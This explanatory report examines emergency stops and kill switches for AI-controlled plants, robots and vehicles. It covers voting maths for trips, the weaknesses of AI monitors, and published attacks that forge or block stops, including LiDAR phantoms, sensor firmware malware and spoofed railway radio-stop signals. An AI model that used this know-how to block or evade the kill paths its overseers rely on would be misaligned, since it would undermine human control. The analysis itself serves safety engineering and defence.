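# Emergency stops in AI-controlled systems: what they cost and how they can be attacked

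## What a kill path is and what it consists of

An emergency stop is a way to halt a machine or an industrial process before it does harm. The familiar form is a red button on a machine, but refineries and chemical plants also have automatic systems that shut valves when pressure or temperature climbs too high. Artificial intelligence (AI) now runs some of the equipment that these stops protect, as well as robots, vehicles and software services that act without a person approving each step. The owners of these systems, and increasingly governments, want to be able to halt them if the AI goes wrong. But a stop interrupts whatever the system was doing, some systems are hard to stop safely, and an intruder could use the stop mechanism to halt a plant.

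A *kill path* is everything that lets a person or an automatic monitor halt a running system, from whatever starts the stop to the condition in which the system comes to rest. A button or valve is only one part of it. The more common phrase, "kill switch", suggests a single device. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji use that phrase more loosely in *AI Kill Switches*, a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They apply it to any means by which an organisation can rapidly shut down a process that it believes is contributing to a harmful event. They say such a switch can be in the hardware, its power supply, the network or the software. Each of these offers narrow and broad options, such as blocking one network address or many, or disconnecting one chip or a whole data centre.

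### From trigger to restart

The chain begins with a *trigger*, the person, sensor or monitor that starts the stop. Around an industrial robot, this may be a worker pressing a button or a presence-sensing device. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, lists light curtains, safety mats, scanners and camera systems as such devices in its technical manual. In software, the trigger may be a program that checks an AI agent's actions against its permissions.

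The next step is deciding whether to stop the system. A button wired to a power contactor leaves almost nothing to decide, because pressing it gives the order to stop. Sensors need logic that compares a reading with a limit, and plants often use several sensors and a voting rule so that one faulty instrument can't determine the outcome alone. When the trigger is a report that an AI model in a data centre is doing harm, people have to decide. Feldgoise and colleagues list the questions they need to answer first: where the incident originates, which measure would halt it with the least disruption, who controls that measure, how to reach them, and how anyone will check that it worked. Answering these questions could easily take longer than all the other steps combined.

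The order travels along a *stop channel*, which may be a wire, a radio link or a computer network, to the equipment that carries it out. In a chemical plant this equipment is usually a valve, in an electrical system a breaker, and on a robot a brake. For an AI model that customers reach over the internet, it can be the access gateway, the server that admits or refuses their requests. As Feldgoise and colleagues point out, the party with technical control of this equipment need not be the AI's developer or owner, so an outside company may be able to halt the system.

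The *safe state* is the condition in which a halted system does the least harm. For a robot arm, this normally means standing still. According to OSHA, an industrial robot in most circumstances reaches its safe state automatically when a worker enters the guarded space. Other systems have no safe state that is simple to reach. Stopping does not make an aircraft in flight safe, or a vessel in which a reaction keeps producing heat after the pumps stop.

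The kill path also includes restart, because a stop doesn't protect people if it ends at the wrong moment. OSHA describes an accident in which a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was still in automatic mode. Once clean, the sensor sent the signal to resume, and the robot continued its programmed path and struck the worker. In another case, someone accidentally tripped a power switch while a colleague was servicing an assembly robot, and the arm hit the colleague's hand. Electrical safety standards prohibit a robot from moving merely because its power has come on, and OSHA lists a violation of that rule as one possible cause.

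### Switching off the AI, the plant or the power

"Shutting the system down" can mean disconnecting the AI while the plant keeps running, perhaps less efficiently, under a *fallback controller*, which is either a simpler automatic controller or a human crew. It can also mean stopping the plant itself, regardless of who or what was controlling it, or cutting the power to its motors and actuators. People tend to treat these last two as the same.

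Cutting a machine's power, stopping its motion and disconnecting the AI are three different things. A heavy machine keeps moving for a while after it loses power, and Schneider Electric's *Definitions*, a set of product safety notes, warns operators to keep everyone out of the area while it coasts down. A machine can also stand still with its drives live, and disconnecting the AI doesn't necessarily slow anything. A worker who takes "the AI is off" to mean "the arm has stopped" could walk into a moving robot. An operator who only wanted to disconnect the AI may lose a day's production if the one available button stops the plant.

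### Buttons, trips and remote switches

The emergency stop button is the simplest kill path in common use. *Stop and emergency stop function*, by the motor drive maker Kollmorgen, describes it as the fastest possible shutdown in a dangerous situation, triggered by hand by a single person. That person has to be at the machine, which limits who can press the button, whether in an emergency or out of malice.

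In an automatic safety trip, a sensor detects a dangerous condition and the logic connected to it triggers the stop without human action. In robotics, this is usually called a protective stop. *5.1 Robot Safety Basics*, part of Microsoft's internal safety rules, requires every robot system to have a protective stop and an independent emergency stop. Both must halt all robot motion and the other hazardous functions in the robot's work cell. Their independence is meant to prevent a fault that disables one from also disabling the other.

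A remote kill switch stops a machine over a network or a radio link. The operator, the manufacturer, a cloud company or a state may hold it, and US policymakers have proposed making such switches compulsory for AI systems. One person can halt a thousand machines in places nobody could reach in time. But the holder usually cannot see what a machine is doing at that moment, the command may not get through, and an attacker does not have to enter the building.

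Whatever sets off a stop, engineers still have to choose how the machine comes to rest. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, has three stop categories, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, a page from a robot maker's manual, set out as follows:

- Category 0: the machine loses power immediately.
- Category 1: the machine comes to rest in an orderly, controlled way, and loses power once it has stopped.
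- Category 2: the machine comes to rest under control and keeps its power.

Schneider Electric calls category 0 an uncontrolled stop. On a robot arm, each joint brakes as fast as it can, and the arm may leave its programmed path, according to Universal Robots' *Glossary*. In a category 1 stop, the arm keeps to the path. Universal Robots reserves category 0 for cases in which the robot exceeds a safety limit or the safety-related part of the control system develops a fault. This makes sense because a controlled stop requires a working controller. If an AI steers the machine, its failure may have prompted the stop, so a category 1 stop needs something simpler than the AI to do the braking.

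Category 2 exists largely for convenience, since it lets the robot get back to work sooner and reduces wear on its contactors. OSHA describes it as a monitored standstill. When a worker enters the robot's space, the robot halts with its power on while sensors keep monitoring the space, and it may resume by itself once the worker has left. This is safe only as long as the detection works.

An emergency stop button must not use category 2, which leaves the drives powered. Kollmorgen gives wiring examples for the button in categories 0 and 1, and Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* assigns it to category 1. Cutting the power because the electricity itself is the danger, as when someone is receiving a shock, is called emergency switching off. Eaton, a maker of electrical equipment, notes that the 2006 European machinery directive uses only the term "emergency stop", which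 may be one reason people confuse the two.

### How an AI-run plant is built

The stop categories suit machines with motors. A chemical plant handles a continuous flow of hot and often flammable material, and its controls are arranged in layers.

The lowest layer is the ordinary control loop. A controller measures a quantity, such as the level of liquid in a tank, and compares it with a target, the *set point*. It moves a valve by an amount that depends on the current deviation, how much deviation has accumulated and how fast the deviation is changing. Engineers call this PID control, for proportional, integral and derivative. A plant has many such loops, and operators supervise them through a distributed control system (DCS), the plant's central control computers and screens.

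An operator can choose the set points for the loops, or a program called advanced process control (APC) can update them in real time using a mathematical model of the plant. An AI can now also set them. Usually the AI changes only the set points, and the loops beneath it move the valves.

The *safety instrumented system* is separate from normal control. It consists of sensors, logic, and valves or breakers that bring the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a dangerous limit. Because it is separate, it should trip the plant at that limit whatever the cause, even if the AI chooses a bad set point and the control loops drive the plant towards it.

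Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese automation company, distinguishes three degrees of AI involvement. In the first, the AI suggests set points and a person enters them. In the second, the AI enters the set points itself. In the third, which Yokogawa calls autonomous control, the AI bypasses the set points and controls the valve positions directly. If someone disconnects the AI, an operator can carry on without its suggestions, and a control loop can hold its last set point, but valves that were under the AI's direct control need something or someone else to move them.

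The best-documented plant of this kind, run by ENEOS Materials in Yokkaichi, Japan, is of the third type. It distils butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from a mixture of hydrocarbons with similar boiling points. Operators of one distillation column had to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible in place of fresh steam. Neither proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control nor advanced process control (APC) could do both, so the operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*.

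Yokogawa and the plant's staff trained a reinforcement-learning model, a program that learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest score, on a simulator of the column. They checked its behaviour against past and live plant data. For six months, operators then read the model's recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the DCS. After that, the AI controlled the valves itself for 35 days in January and February 2022, without a manual takeover or a batch outside specification. After a longer trial, Yokogawa (2023) reported that the AI kept control stable through seasonal temperature swings of about 40°C and used 40% less steam than manual control. ENEOS adopted the system for regular use, and Control Global reports that by 2026 it had run for more than four years.

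Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said in Control Global's report that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier" there. Fixed rules limit what the AI can do with the valves. The DCS alarms remain active, and so do the interlocks, which prevent equipment from starting unless certain conditions hold. The DCS also works with separate emergency shutoff and fire protection systems. Operators can stop the AI and return to conventional operation.

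So Yokkaichi has at least two kill paths, one that disconnects the AI and one that trips the process. Disconnecting the AI has modest drawbacks because it returns the column to "conventional operation", which meant people moving two valves by hand. If manual control still performs as it did before the trial, it will use about two thirds more steam for the same job. It also relies on the crew still being good at a task the AI has done since 2022, and that skill may fade.

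The human part of this path involved some hesitation early on. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls several phone calls during the 35 days from operators asking whether it was all right to stop the AI. They were nervous because it was moving the valves in ways that had not occurred to them. The same staff say they had no worries because they could always stop the AI. Both can be true, but phoning for permission adds a step that could delay the stop in a fast-moving upset.

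Newer projects follow the same layered pattern. At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several coordinated AI agents control the removal of acid gas from natural gas. Yokogawa (2025) says it connected them to the existing control system to use the plant's safety functions. It reports initial savings of 10% to 15% in steam and in amine, the absorbing chemical, but a detailed evaluation is still under way. The petrochemical company Borouge and the automation firm Honeywell completed a proof of concept for AI-run operations at Ruwais in Abu Dhabi, according to *Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026). Honeywell's product is an AI layer on top of its existing control system that recommends corrective actions and sometimes executes them, according to Indian Chemical News' *Honeywell pushes industrial automation toward autonomous control rooms with Borouge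 pilot in UAE* (2026). Chemical Processing's *What Does It Take to Deploy Autonomous Control in a Chemical Plant?* reports that the chemical company Evonik plans to start new functions in an advisory mode and later let them act on their own within defined safety boundaries.

Nearly all of this comes from companies with something to sell. Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's coverage, and Sakura was speaking at Yokogawa's own user conference. Their accounts are probably reliable on how the layers fit together, but they are much weaker evidence of how well the stops work, because nobody had to disconnect the AI in earnest during the 35 days without a manual takeover.

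### Two errors and three aims

A kill path can fail in two ways. A *false stop* is one that a fault, a mistake or an attack causes when there is no real hazard. A *failed stop* is one that was needed but did not happen. In an OSHA example of a failed stop, a worker entered a robot's space during automatic operation and the robot pinned the worker against a post. One possible cause is guarding so incomplete that a person could get in without setting off a protective stop. Designers can make failed stops rarer by adding more triggers and setting them to react sooner, but these changes tend to cause more false stops, and after enough of those, operators may be tempted to switch the triggers off.

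Operators want kill paths mainly because they fear an AI failure that nobody can interrupt. Gartner (2026), a consultancy, forecasts that by 2028 badly configured AI will shut down critical national infrastructure in a G20 country, and it urges security chiefs to install a kill switch or another override that only authorised operators can use. The announcement gives no probability and explains no method, so the forecast is best read as a consultancy's opinion about where the danger lies. Its example is more useful. An AI that balances a power grid misreads demand as instability and needlessly isolates parts of the grid or cuts off customers. In this case the AI itself triggers a false stop. The right remedy is to disconnect the AI and keep the grid running, because a kill switch that also shut down the grid would make the outage worse.

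An attacker can exploit the same machinery with three aims. One is to cause a *forged stop*, which is a false stop that someone triggers on purpose. A well-built kill path makes this attack more effective because the plant responds to a convincing fake command as promptly and reliably as to a real one. The harm depends on which path the attacker reaches. At a plant like Yokkaichi, a forged order to disconnect the AI would waste steam and keep the crew busy, while a forged trip would halt the column.

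An attacker may also aim to block a stop, by cutting the channel or tampering with the trigger or the logic, so that the system fails to stop at the next real hazard. This kind of attack can stay hidden for a long time, because a kill path is idle nearly all the time and a blocked one looks the same as a working one unless someone tests it.

The third aim is to use the stop equipment for something other than a stop. Valves and breakers that can bring a plant to a safe state can also damage it if someone operates them in the wrong order or at the wrong time, and anyone who controls a remote off switch can demand money for not using it. The safety controller is the most valuable target because it commands that equipment and is the last automatic barrier against an accident. In the Triton attack, intruders reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant.

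## How the decision to stop is made, and how often it is wrong

The sensor readings that trigger a plant's emergency stop can be wrong. A pressure sensor may stick at a normal value while the pressure climbs, which can prevent a needed stop. It may also jump to a high value while the pressure is normal, which can cause an unnecessary stop. In a plant with several sensors, the voting rule sets how many readings must be out of range before the plant stops, and this determines how often each error happens.

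*M-out-of-N voting* stops the system when at least M of N independent channels signal for a stop. A channel is one complete means of detecting the hazard, usually a sensor and its wiring. Engineers write the rule as MooN, so a lone sensor is 1oo1, or "one out of one". A 1oo2 system stops if either of its two sensors signals for it, a 2oo2 system stops only if both do, and a 2oo3 system stops if any two of its three do.

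### Failed stops and false stops under voting

A *dangerous undetected failure* leaves a channel unable to signal a stop, and nobody notices until the next test. A *safe failure* makes a channel signal a stop when there is no hazard. It is called "safe" on the assumption that a stopped plant does no harm.

D is the yearly rate of dangerous undetected failures in one channel, and S is the yearly rate of safe failures. T is the time between tests and R is the time a repair takes, both in years.

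A fault that occurs at a random moment stays hidden for half the test interval on average. A single channel is therefore dead for a fraction DT/2 of the time. This is its failed-stop probability, the chance that it won't respond when a hazard arises. A 1oo2 system fails only if both channels are dead. At time t after the last test, the chance of that is about (Dt)², which averages (DT)²/3 over the interval. Squaring DT/2 would give (DT)²/4, which is too low because both channels are most likely to be dead late in the interval. Groot (2025), in *Simplified formulae for complex architectures*, corrects for this by multiplying the square of the single-channel figure by 4/3.

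In a 2oo2 system, one dead channel blocks the stop, so a blocked stop is twice as likely as with a single channel. In a 2oo3 system, any two dead channels block it. Because there are three possible pairs, a blocked stop is three times as likely as in a 1oo2 system, which has only one pair.

Similar reasoning gives the false-stop rates. In a 1oo2 system, either channel can stop the plant by itself, so false stops occur at a combined rate of 2S. In a 2oo2 system, one channel must fail first, also at a combined rate of 2S, and the other must then fail before the first is repaired, which has a probability of SR. In a 2oo3 system, any of the three channels can fail first, and either of the remaining two can fail second.

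| Design | Failed-stop probability | False stops a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | DT/2 | S |
| 1oo2 | (DT)²/3 | 2S |
| 2oo2 | DT | 2S²R |
| 2oo3 | (DT)² | 6S²R |

IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries, requires a maximum false-stop rate for each safety function but has no formula for calculating it. Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, fills the gap with a version for any M and N, and gives the matching formula for failed stops:

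Failed-stop probability = N! / [(M−1)! × (N−M+2)!] × (DT)^(N−M+1)

False stops a year = N! / [(M−1)! × (N−M)!] × S^M × R^(M−1)

The exponents of D and S are the numbers of channels that must fail together. The system fails to stop when at least N−M+1 channels are dead, and it stops unnecessarily when at least M channels falsely call for a stop.

Suppose that each sensor has a dangerous undetected failure once in 50 years (0.02 a year) and a safe failure once in ten years. Technicians test each sensor yearly, and a repair takes 24 hours. The table below gives the results for fully independent channels and for channels where 5% of failures have a common cause that affects every channel at once.

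| Design | Failed-stop probability, independent | With 5% common cause | False stops a year, independent | With 5% common cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1oo2 | 0.00013 | 0.00062 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2oo2 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00005 | 0.0050 |
| 2oo3 | 0.0004 | 0.00086 | 0.00016 | 0.0051 |

If the channels fail independently, adding a second sensor so that either one can trigger a stop (1oo2) makes a failed stop 75 times less likely but doubles the false stops. Requiring both sensors to agree (2oo2) almost eliminates false stops but makes the system twice as likely as a single sensor to miss a real hazard. Adding a third sensor and requiring any two to agree (2oo3) does well on both measures.

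The two kinds of figure aren't directly comparable, because a failed stop can occur only when there is a hazard. If a real hazard arises once a decade, the single sensor misses one every 1,000 years and stops the plant unnecessarily once every ten years.

Sensors can also fail together from a common cause. Those from the same maker can share a defect, and one technician can miscalibrate all three. The usual correction adds a term for these shared failures, bDT/2 for failed stops and bS for false ones, where b is the common-cause share. In the example these terms are 0.0005 and 0.005. The first accounts for about four fifths of the 1oo2 system's failed-stop probability and more than half of the 2oo3 system's. The second accounts for nearly all the false stops in the 2oo2 and 2oo3 designs. Adding a third identical sensor to the 1oo2 system, making it 1oo3, would lower the failed-stop probability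 only from 0.00062 to about 0.0005, so it makes more sense to buy a different kind of sensor.

These are order-of-magnitude estimates. PTQ (2024), a refining trade magazine, prints the same four failed-stop values in its own example and advises against using such formulas for real calculations. Its false-stop formula uses the time between tests where Ye uses the repair time. With that formula, the 2oo3 system above would have 0.024 false stops a year even without common causes, about 150 times the earlier figure of 0.00016. The lower figure depends on somebody noticing the odd reading and fixing the sensor within a day.

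The 5% share is also an assumption, and the true share may differ between false stops and failed stops. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, point out that a stuck actuator can keep a shutdown valve from closing but cannot make it close early. They also compare three sets of formulas. One set doubles the common-cause term for 2oo3, which would give 0.01 false stops a year in this example. *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems* also finds weaknesses in the available false-stop formulas. For failed stops, the fuller formulas in *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) also count the failures that a channel's own diagnostics detect, and give them a separate common-cause share.

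*Calculation of PFD using RBD*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, applies the failed-stop probability only to safety functions that are independent of the normal control system and have to act less than once a year. An AI controller could break the first condition by taking its readings from the same sensors as the trip, and the second by pushing the plant to its trip limit every month in search of efficiency.

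Some false stops involve no fault. Lundteigen and Rausand describe fire detectors triggered by reflected sunlight and by a welder's torch, whose flame is real but doesn't call for a shutdown. Voting does little to prevent these stops if every detector in the room receives the same light. In Lundteigen and Rausand's formulas, such events add directly to the false-stop rate, whatever M and N are.

### Replacing chance with an attacker

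Voting protects against random faults because independent faults seldom occur at the same time. The probabilities above don't apply to an attacker, who can cause faults in several channels at once. Protection against an attack depends on how many channels the attacker has to control.

An attacker must make M channels signal a stop to force one, or silence N−M+1 channels to block one. These two numbers add up to N+1, whatever M is. Lundteigen and Rausand have the equivalent result for faults. A system with N channels can tolerate N−M dead channels and M−1 that signal falsely, and the attacker needs one more than the tolerated number in each case.

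If a plant with five sensors stops when any one of them signals a hazard (M = 1), an attacker can force a stop by compromising one sensor but must compromise all five to block one. If all five must signal (M = 5), these numbers are reversed. If three must signal (M = 3), either attack takes three sensors. Raising M makes a stop harder to force but easier to block, and only adding independent channels can make both attacks harder. The smallest design in which no single channel can force or block a stop is two out of three (2oo3). The same count applies to people when several of them must approve a stop order.

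The designer can use this to choose M. It should be low where a stop does little harm and a missed hazard could kill someone, and higher where the stop itself is dangerous. A designer who has three channels and is equally worried about unnecessary stops and missed hazards will choose 2oo3.

The count applies separately to each part of the kill path, and an attacker will target the weakest. Ye gives the example of a pipeline with three pressure sensors in a two-out-of-three (2oo3) arrangement, a single logic unit and two shutdown valves, either of which can stop the flow. An attacker would need to control two sensors to force or block a stop through them. But controlling the logic unit is enough to do either, and closing one valve is enough to force a stop. A fourth sensor would not fix the weaknesses in the logic unit and valves, though it might still be worth buying for ordinary reliability.

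Sensors must meet a stricter standard of independence for security than for the reliability calculation. If three sensors run the same software with the same security hole, an attacker who can enter one can probably enter all three. The common-cause share for that attack is close to 100%, even if the sensors rarely break down together, so three of them on one network are about as secure as one. Using different makers, measuring principles and networks brings the number of independent channels closer to N, but adds maintenance work.

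Repairs can reduce the number of sensors an attacker must compromise. If a technician removes one sensor from a two-out-of-three (2oo3) system, leaving two, the number of compromised sensors needed to force a stop and the number needed to block one add up to three. A single compromised sensor can then force a stop if the system counts the missing channel as a vote to stop, or block a stop if the system counts it as silent.

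### When the trigger is a statistical or AI monitor

A pressure trip compares one number with a limit. Many of the failures people fear from an AI controller don't show up in any single number, so the trigger may have to be a program, such as a statistical model or another AI, that classifies the system's behaviour as normal or abnormal. Such a monitor can be wrong even when all its parts work, and even a small error rate becomes a problem when real hazards are rare.

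Suppose a real hazard arises once in 100,000 hours, or about once in 11 years. The monitor catches 99% of hazards and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of the hours without a hazard. A plant that runs all year (8,760 hours) can then expect about nine false stops and 0.087 genuine ones. Only about one stop in 100 is genuine, so an operator who has been through 50 false ones will have good reason to doubt the next.

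If each stop costs $1 million, the stops cost nearly $9 million a year, and the monitor averts 0.087 accidents a year. The monitor therefore pays for itself only if each averted accident would have cost more than about $100 million. In general, the break-even loss per accident equals the cost of one stop divided by the share of stops that are genuine. Some accidents at large chemical plants would easily exceed $100 million in losses, but most warehouse robot accidents would not.

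All these inputs are assumed round numbers. The calculation also assumes that the plant runs without a break, that every alarm causes a full stop, that a genuine stop always prevents the whole loss, and that a false stop costs money but endangers nobody. Finally, it assumes that nobody is attacking the monitor and that nothing else would have caught the hazard.

That last assumption matters most, because a plant rarely relies on the AI alone to prevent accidents. If the single pressure trip from the earlier example covers the same hazards and fails independently, it already stops 99 of every 100 accidents. The monitor can then prevent only the remaining one, and the break-even loss rises to about $10 billion. An AI monitor is easier to justify for hazards that a conventional trip can't detect.

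A false-alarm rate of 0.1% an hour may also be optimistic. Stefan Axelsson made the base-rate argument for computer intrusion detection in 2000. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), most machine-learning detectors in that field still flagged about one harmless event in 100, and few got as low as one in 1,000. *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024) warns of the same problem in programs that look for rare damage in structures.

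Those are rates per event, and a monitor may process many events in an hour. One that checks the plant every second and wrongly flags one check in 1,000 would raise 3.6 false alarms an hour. To get down to 0.1% an hour, it could make only one error in 3.6 million checks. The requirement is somewhat looser in practice, because consecutive readings are similar, so errors tend to come in bursts, and each burst causes only one stop. A buyer can still learn little from a vendor's claim of "99.9% accuracy" without knowing what the percentage measures.

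Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% hardly helps, because it doesn't reduce false stops. Cutting false alarms tenfold makes one stop in 11 genuine and lowers the break-even loss to about $11 million. One way to reduce false alarms is 2oo2 voting, which stops the system only if two monitors both raise an alarm. If their errors were independent, both would raise a false alarm in the same hour only about once in 114 years, and nine stops in ten would be genuine. But two models trained on the same data tend to make errors in the same situations. If they share 5% of their false alarms, the plant has a false stop roughly every two years, and about one stop in six is genuine.

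The alarm could also hand the plant to a fallback controller instead of shutting it down. If a false alarm then cost, say, $10,000, the original monitor would break even when each averted loss was about $1 million. This works only for hazards that end when the AI is disconnected. At a plant like the one in Yokkaichi, where operators can take over the valves by hand, a monitor prone to false alarms seems much better used this way than to trigger a full trip.

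### Forged sensor input that makes vehicles brake

An attacker can also cause a stop by giving a working monitor something false to detect. Crafted text can make a language model halt this way, but the best measurements come from automated vehicles, where a neural network detects obstacles in the sensor data and the planning software brakes if one lies ahead. Most of the experiments target the LiDAR, a sensor that times reflected laser pulses to build a three-dimensional cloud of points. An attacker who can add a convincing fake obstacle to that cloud can make the vehicle stop without tampering with its brakes.

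Faking an obstacle was hard at first. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes several attempts to replay false laser returns to Apollo, Baidu's driving software. Apollo detected no obstacle in any of them, because a real car fills a much wider part of the laser point cloud, with many more points, than the false returns did. *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020) reports a case study in which an attack on Apollo forced emergency braking from 43 km/h to a standstill in one second.

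More recent work has stopped real vehicles. *Seeing is Deceiving* (Yahia, Alla and colleagues, 2025) did this with ordinary mirrors and no electronics. A LiDAR calculates the position of each point as if the pulse had travelled in a straight line. If a mirror sends the pulse to another surface and back, that surface appears in the point cloud where there is nothing. The researchers drove a Kia Soul at 8 km/h using the Autoware driving software, with a safety driver aboard. The software classified the largest phantom object as a vehicle with 74% confidence.

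The car stopped every time a phantom appeared, though this is not the attack's success rate over all attempts. Depending on the position of the mirrors, it halted well before the turn it was meant to take or braked abruptly partway through. Before these tests, the researchers had simulated the attack with a second car behind the first. In the three mirror arrangements they list for the simulation, the leading car made an emergency stop and the follower ran into it, whereas the same stop at 8 km/h in a car park is a nuisance.

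Hallyburton and Pajic (2026), in *Anywhere, Any-Stymie*, attacked from inside the sensor. With technical help from Ouster, which made the LiDAR, they planted dormant malware in the sensor's firmware and later activated it from about 30 metres away. Their target was a tactical autonomous vehicle that ran its normal production software. They demonstrated three effects, once each:

- The malware put the LiDAR into an error state, and the vehicle made an emergency stop on an empty road.
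- It added person-like objects to the point cloud. The vehicle tried to drive around them and eventually abandoned its mission.
- It removed a traffic barrel from the point cloud, and the vehicle drove into the barrel.

A single run of each shows that the effect is possible, but not how reliably it works. The attacker also needs prior access to the sensor's supply or maintenance chain, which is hard to get. The researchers added the malware to a test version of the firmware, so the experiment did not reveal a flaw in the products Ouster sells.

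The emergency stop on the empty road is an example of *stop on silence*, a design that halts a system when an expected signal is lost. The designers meant it to handle a dead sensor, but it also gave the attacker an easy way to force a stop. To the vehicle's operators, the attack would have looked like an ordinary sensor fault. The design did not protect against a sensor that kept sending plausible but false data.

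The compromised LiDAR alone could both force a stop and block one, even though the vehicle also had cameras that nobody had tampered with. By the count above, N was 1, because the attacker needed only one channel for either attack. Hallyburton and Pajic did not examine the software's internal rules, but they think it relies heavily on LiDAR for the shape and position of nearby obstacles, which would help explain why the cameras did not work as a second channel.

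Even when a second sensor's data counts in the decision, an attacker can forge it along with the first sensor's. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) tested this by inserting matching false objects into the camera images and LiDAR data of 400 recorded street scenes. The detection software accepted 342 of them, or 85.5%, and accepted false cars slightly more often than false pedestrians. The researchers edited the recordings directly, without using a vehicle or a real light source. A roadside attacker would have to line up two forgeries within a fraction of a second while the target moved, so 85.5% is best treated as an upper limit for this method.

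Vehicles may also share what their sensors detect, which lets one compromised car mislead others. In a driving simulation, *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) altered the shared data so that a car in the next lane appeared to be in the targeted car's lane. The targeted car braked without cause on 9 of 12 clear roads and on average lost about half its speed within a second. When the false data instead moved a stopped car out of the way, the targeted car braked late in 4 of 10 cases. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026), also in simulation, forged messages between vehicles, including false reports of emergency braking. In every attack case, the receiving vehicle's software selected speed commands that came from the attacked messages. One false speed report made a car accelerate into a stationary one.

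Even a good detector can leave a vehicle too little time. *PHANTOM* (2025) tested, in simulation, deceptive images on the road. At 50 mph, the software first detected the apparent obstacle 0.18 seconds before a collision seemed likely, so the vehicle could only brake hard and risk being hit from behind.

Fooling a robotaxi's detector is often not enough to stop the vehicle. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks and traced how far the errors travel through a vehicle's software. Hard braking requires an obstacle that appears close, and they judge that forging one within five metres remains difficult against modern sensors and robust detectors. They consider a moving phantom at medium range more practical, because the software that predicts its path can predict a collision. Their review leaves out vehicles in which one neural network does everything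 from sensing to steering, so it's unclear how far their conclusions apply to those.

There is strong evidence that forged input can stop an automated vehicle, but only weak evidence of how often it would succeed in traffic. The high success rates come from simulations or edited recordings, and the tests on real vehicles were either run at low speed or were single demonstrations.

The most obvious fix is to compare readings from different sensors. Yahia and colleagues fitted a thermal camera to their car, and it showed no heat where the LiDAR had placed a phantom. Braking only when both sensors detect an obstacle is 2oo2 voting. A mirror alone could then no longer force a stop, but an attacker could prevent one by hiding a real obstacle from either sensor. In hot weather, real objects may not stand out from the road on the thermal camera, so the rule could cause failed stops even without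 an attacker. A vehicle that slows down when only one sensor detects an obstacle, and brakes hard only when both do, would reduce the harm from both false stops and missed ones.

Hallyburton and Pajic recommend protecting against malware inside the sensor with firmware signing, a secure start-up process and continuing checks that the sensor is running approved code. They put cross-checks between sensors second because an attacker inside the LiDAR can make its false data look normal. Signing offers no protection if someone adds the malware before the manufacturer signs the firmware.

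*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* proposes a detector for attacks on shared data, called PoseGuard, which caught the attack in all 22 simulated runs. That's encouraging, but a detector that misses one attack in ten would still have about a 10% chance of catching all 22. The runs also measured only detection, not how often PoseGuard rejects honest data. On real roads nearly all the shared data will be honest, so the base-rate problem applies here too, and a detector that rejects genuine warnings too often could cause a failed stop.

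## Forged, replayed and jammed stop signals

An attacker who can't fool a machine's sensors may be able to send it a stop order directly. Many machines receive their stop orders by radio or over a network, and anyone who can reach that channel can try to forge an order, replay a genuine one recorded earlier, or jam the channel so that no order gets through.

The usual protection against forging and replaying is *authentication*, a check that a message comes from someone entitled to send it. The sender and receiver share a secret key, which the sender uses to compute a short code sent with each message. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the codes differ. A counter that increases with every message keeps the receiver from accepting an old recording as a new order.

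Many stop channels had no such check, and there were two arguments for leaving it out. First, a stop seemed harmless, the same assumption that lies behind the term "safe failure", so a forged one looked like a nuisance that reduced production. Second, a check could make a stop fail, because a receiver with the wrong key or an out-of-step counter will reject a genuine order. Even a check that works takes time. Another reason was age. Andersson, Balduzzi and colleagues (2019), in *A Security Analysis of Radio Remote Controllers for Industrial Applications*, point out that the radio protocols in such controllers date from decades ago, when attacking them was expensive.

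The first argument has a weakness that applies to any machine. A random fault halts a plant once before a technician fixes it, but an attacker can send the same false stop order again as soon as the plant restarts.

### Polish trains

Polish railways can halt trains remotely with an analogue radio signal called radio-stop, and one transmission can stop all the traffic in an area. Anyone with simple equipment could transmit on the same band, according to Telepolis' *Koniec „Radio-Stop” w starej formie. PKP wprowadza wielką zmianę* (2025). ASIS International's *Polish Pranksters or Russian Saboteurs* cites an estimate by *Wired* magazine that the equipment cost about $30.

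At about 23:30 on 25 August 2023, someone used the signal to stop more than 20 trains near Szczecin, in north-west Poland. Traffic resumed at around 02:00, according to CFTS's *Unauthorized interference in railway operations causing train stoppages increases in Poland*. Industrial Cyber's *Cyber hackers target Polish rail network, cause operational disruptions* reports that 20 trains stopped, both freight and passenger. Two days later, more trains halted between Warsaw and Białystok. On 29 August, false signals stopped 25 passenger trains in four regions, according to TVN24's *Another series of train stoppages due to false alarms*. Radio Gdańsk's *False emergency signals halt trains across Poland* (2023) counts nearly 100 trains stopped or delayed over the weekend.

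Police arrested two men in Białystok that Sunday, one of them a serving police officer, according to *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions*. Some of the transmissions reportedly included the Russian national anthem. When ASIS International published its account, investigators had not said whether the signals came from pranksters or saboteurs.

A spokesman for the track operator, PKP PLK, said the passengers were in no danger. The disruption was also small compared with a traffic control system failure in March 2022, which delayed 1,328 trains and took another 457 out of service, according to INTOSAI Journal's *Crisis Management System on Rail Networks in Poland*. The stops were therefore roughly harmless for any single train, but less so for the network, because the attack was cheap and easy to copy, and the stops recurred within days.

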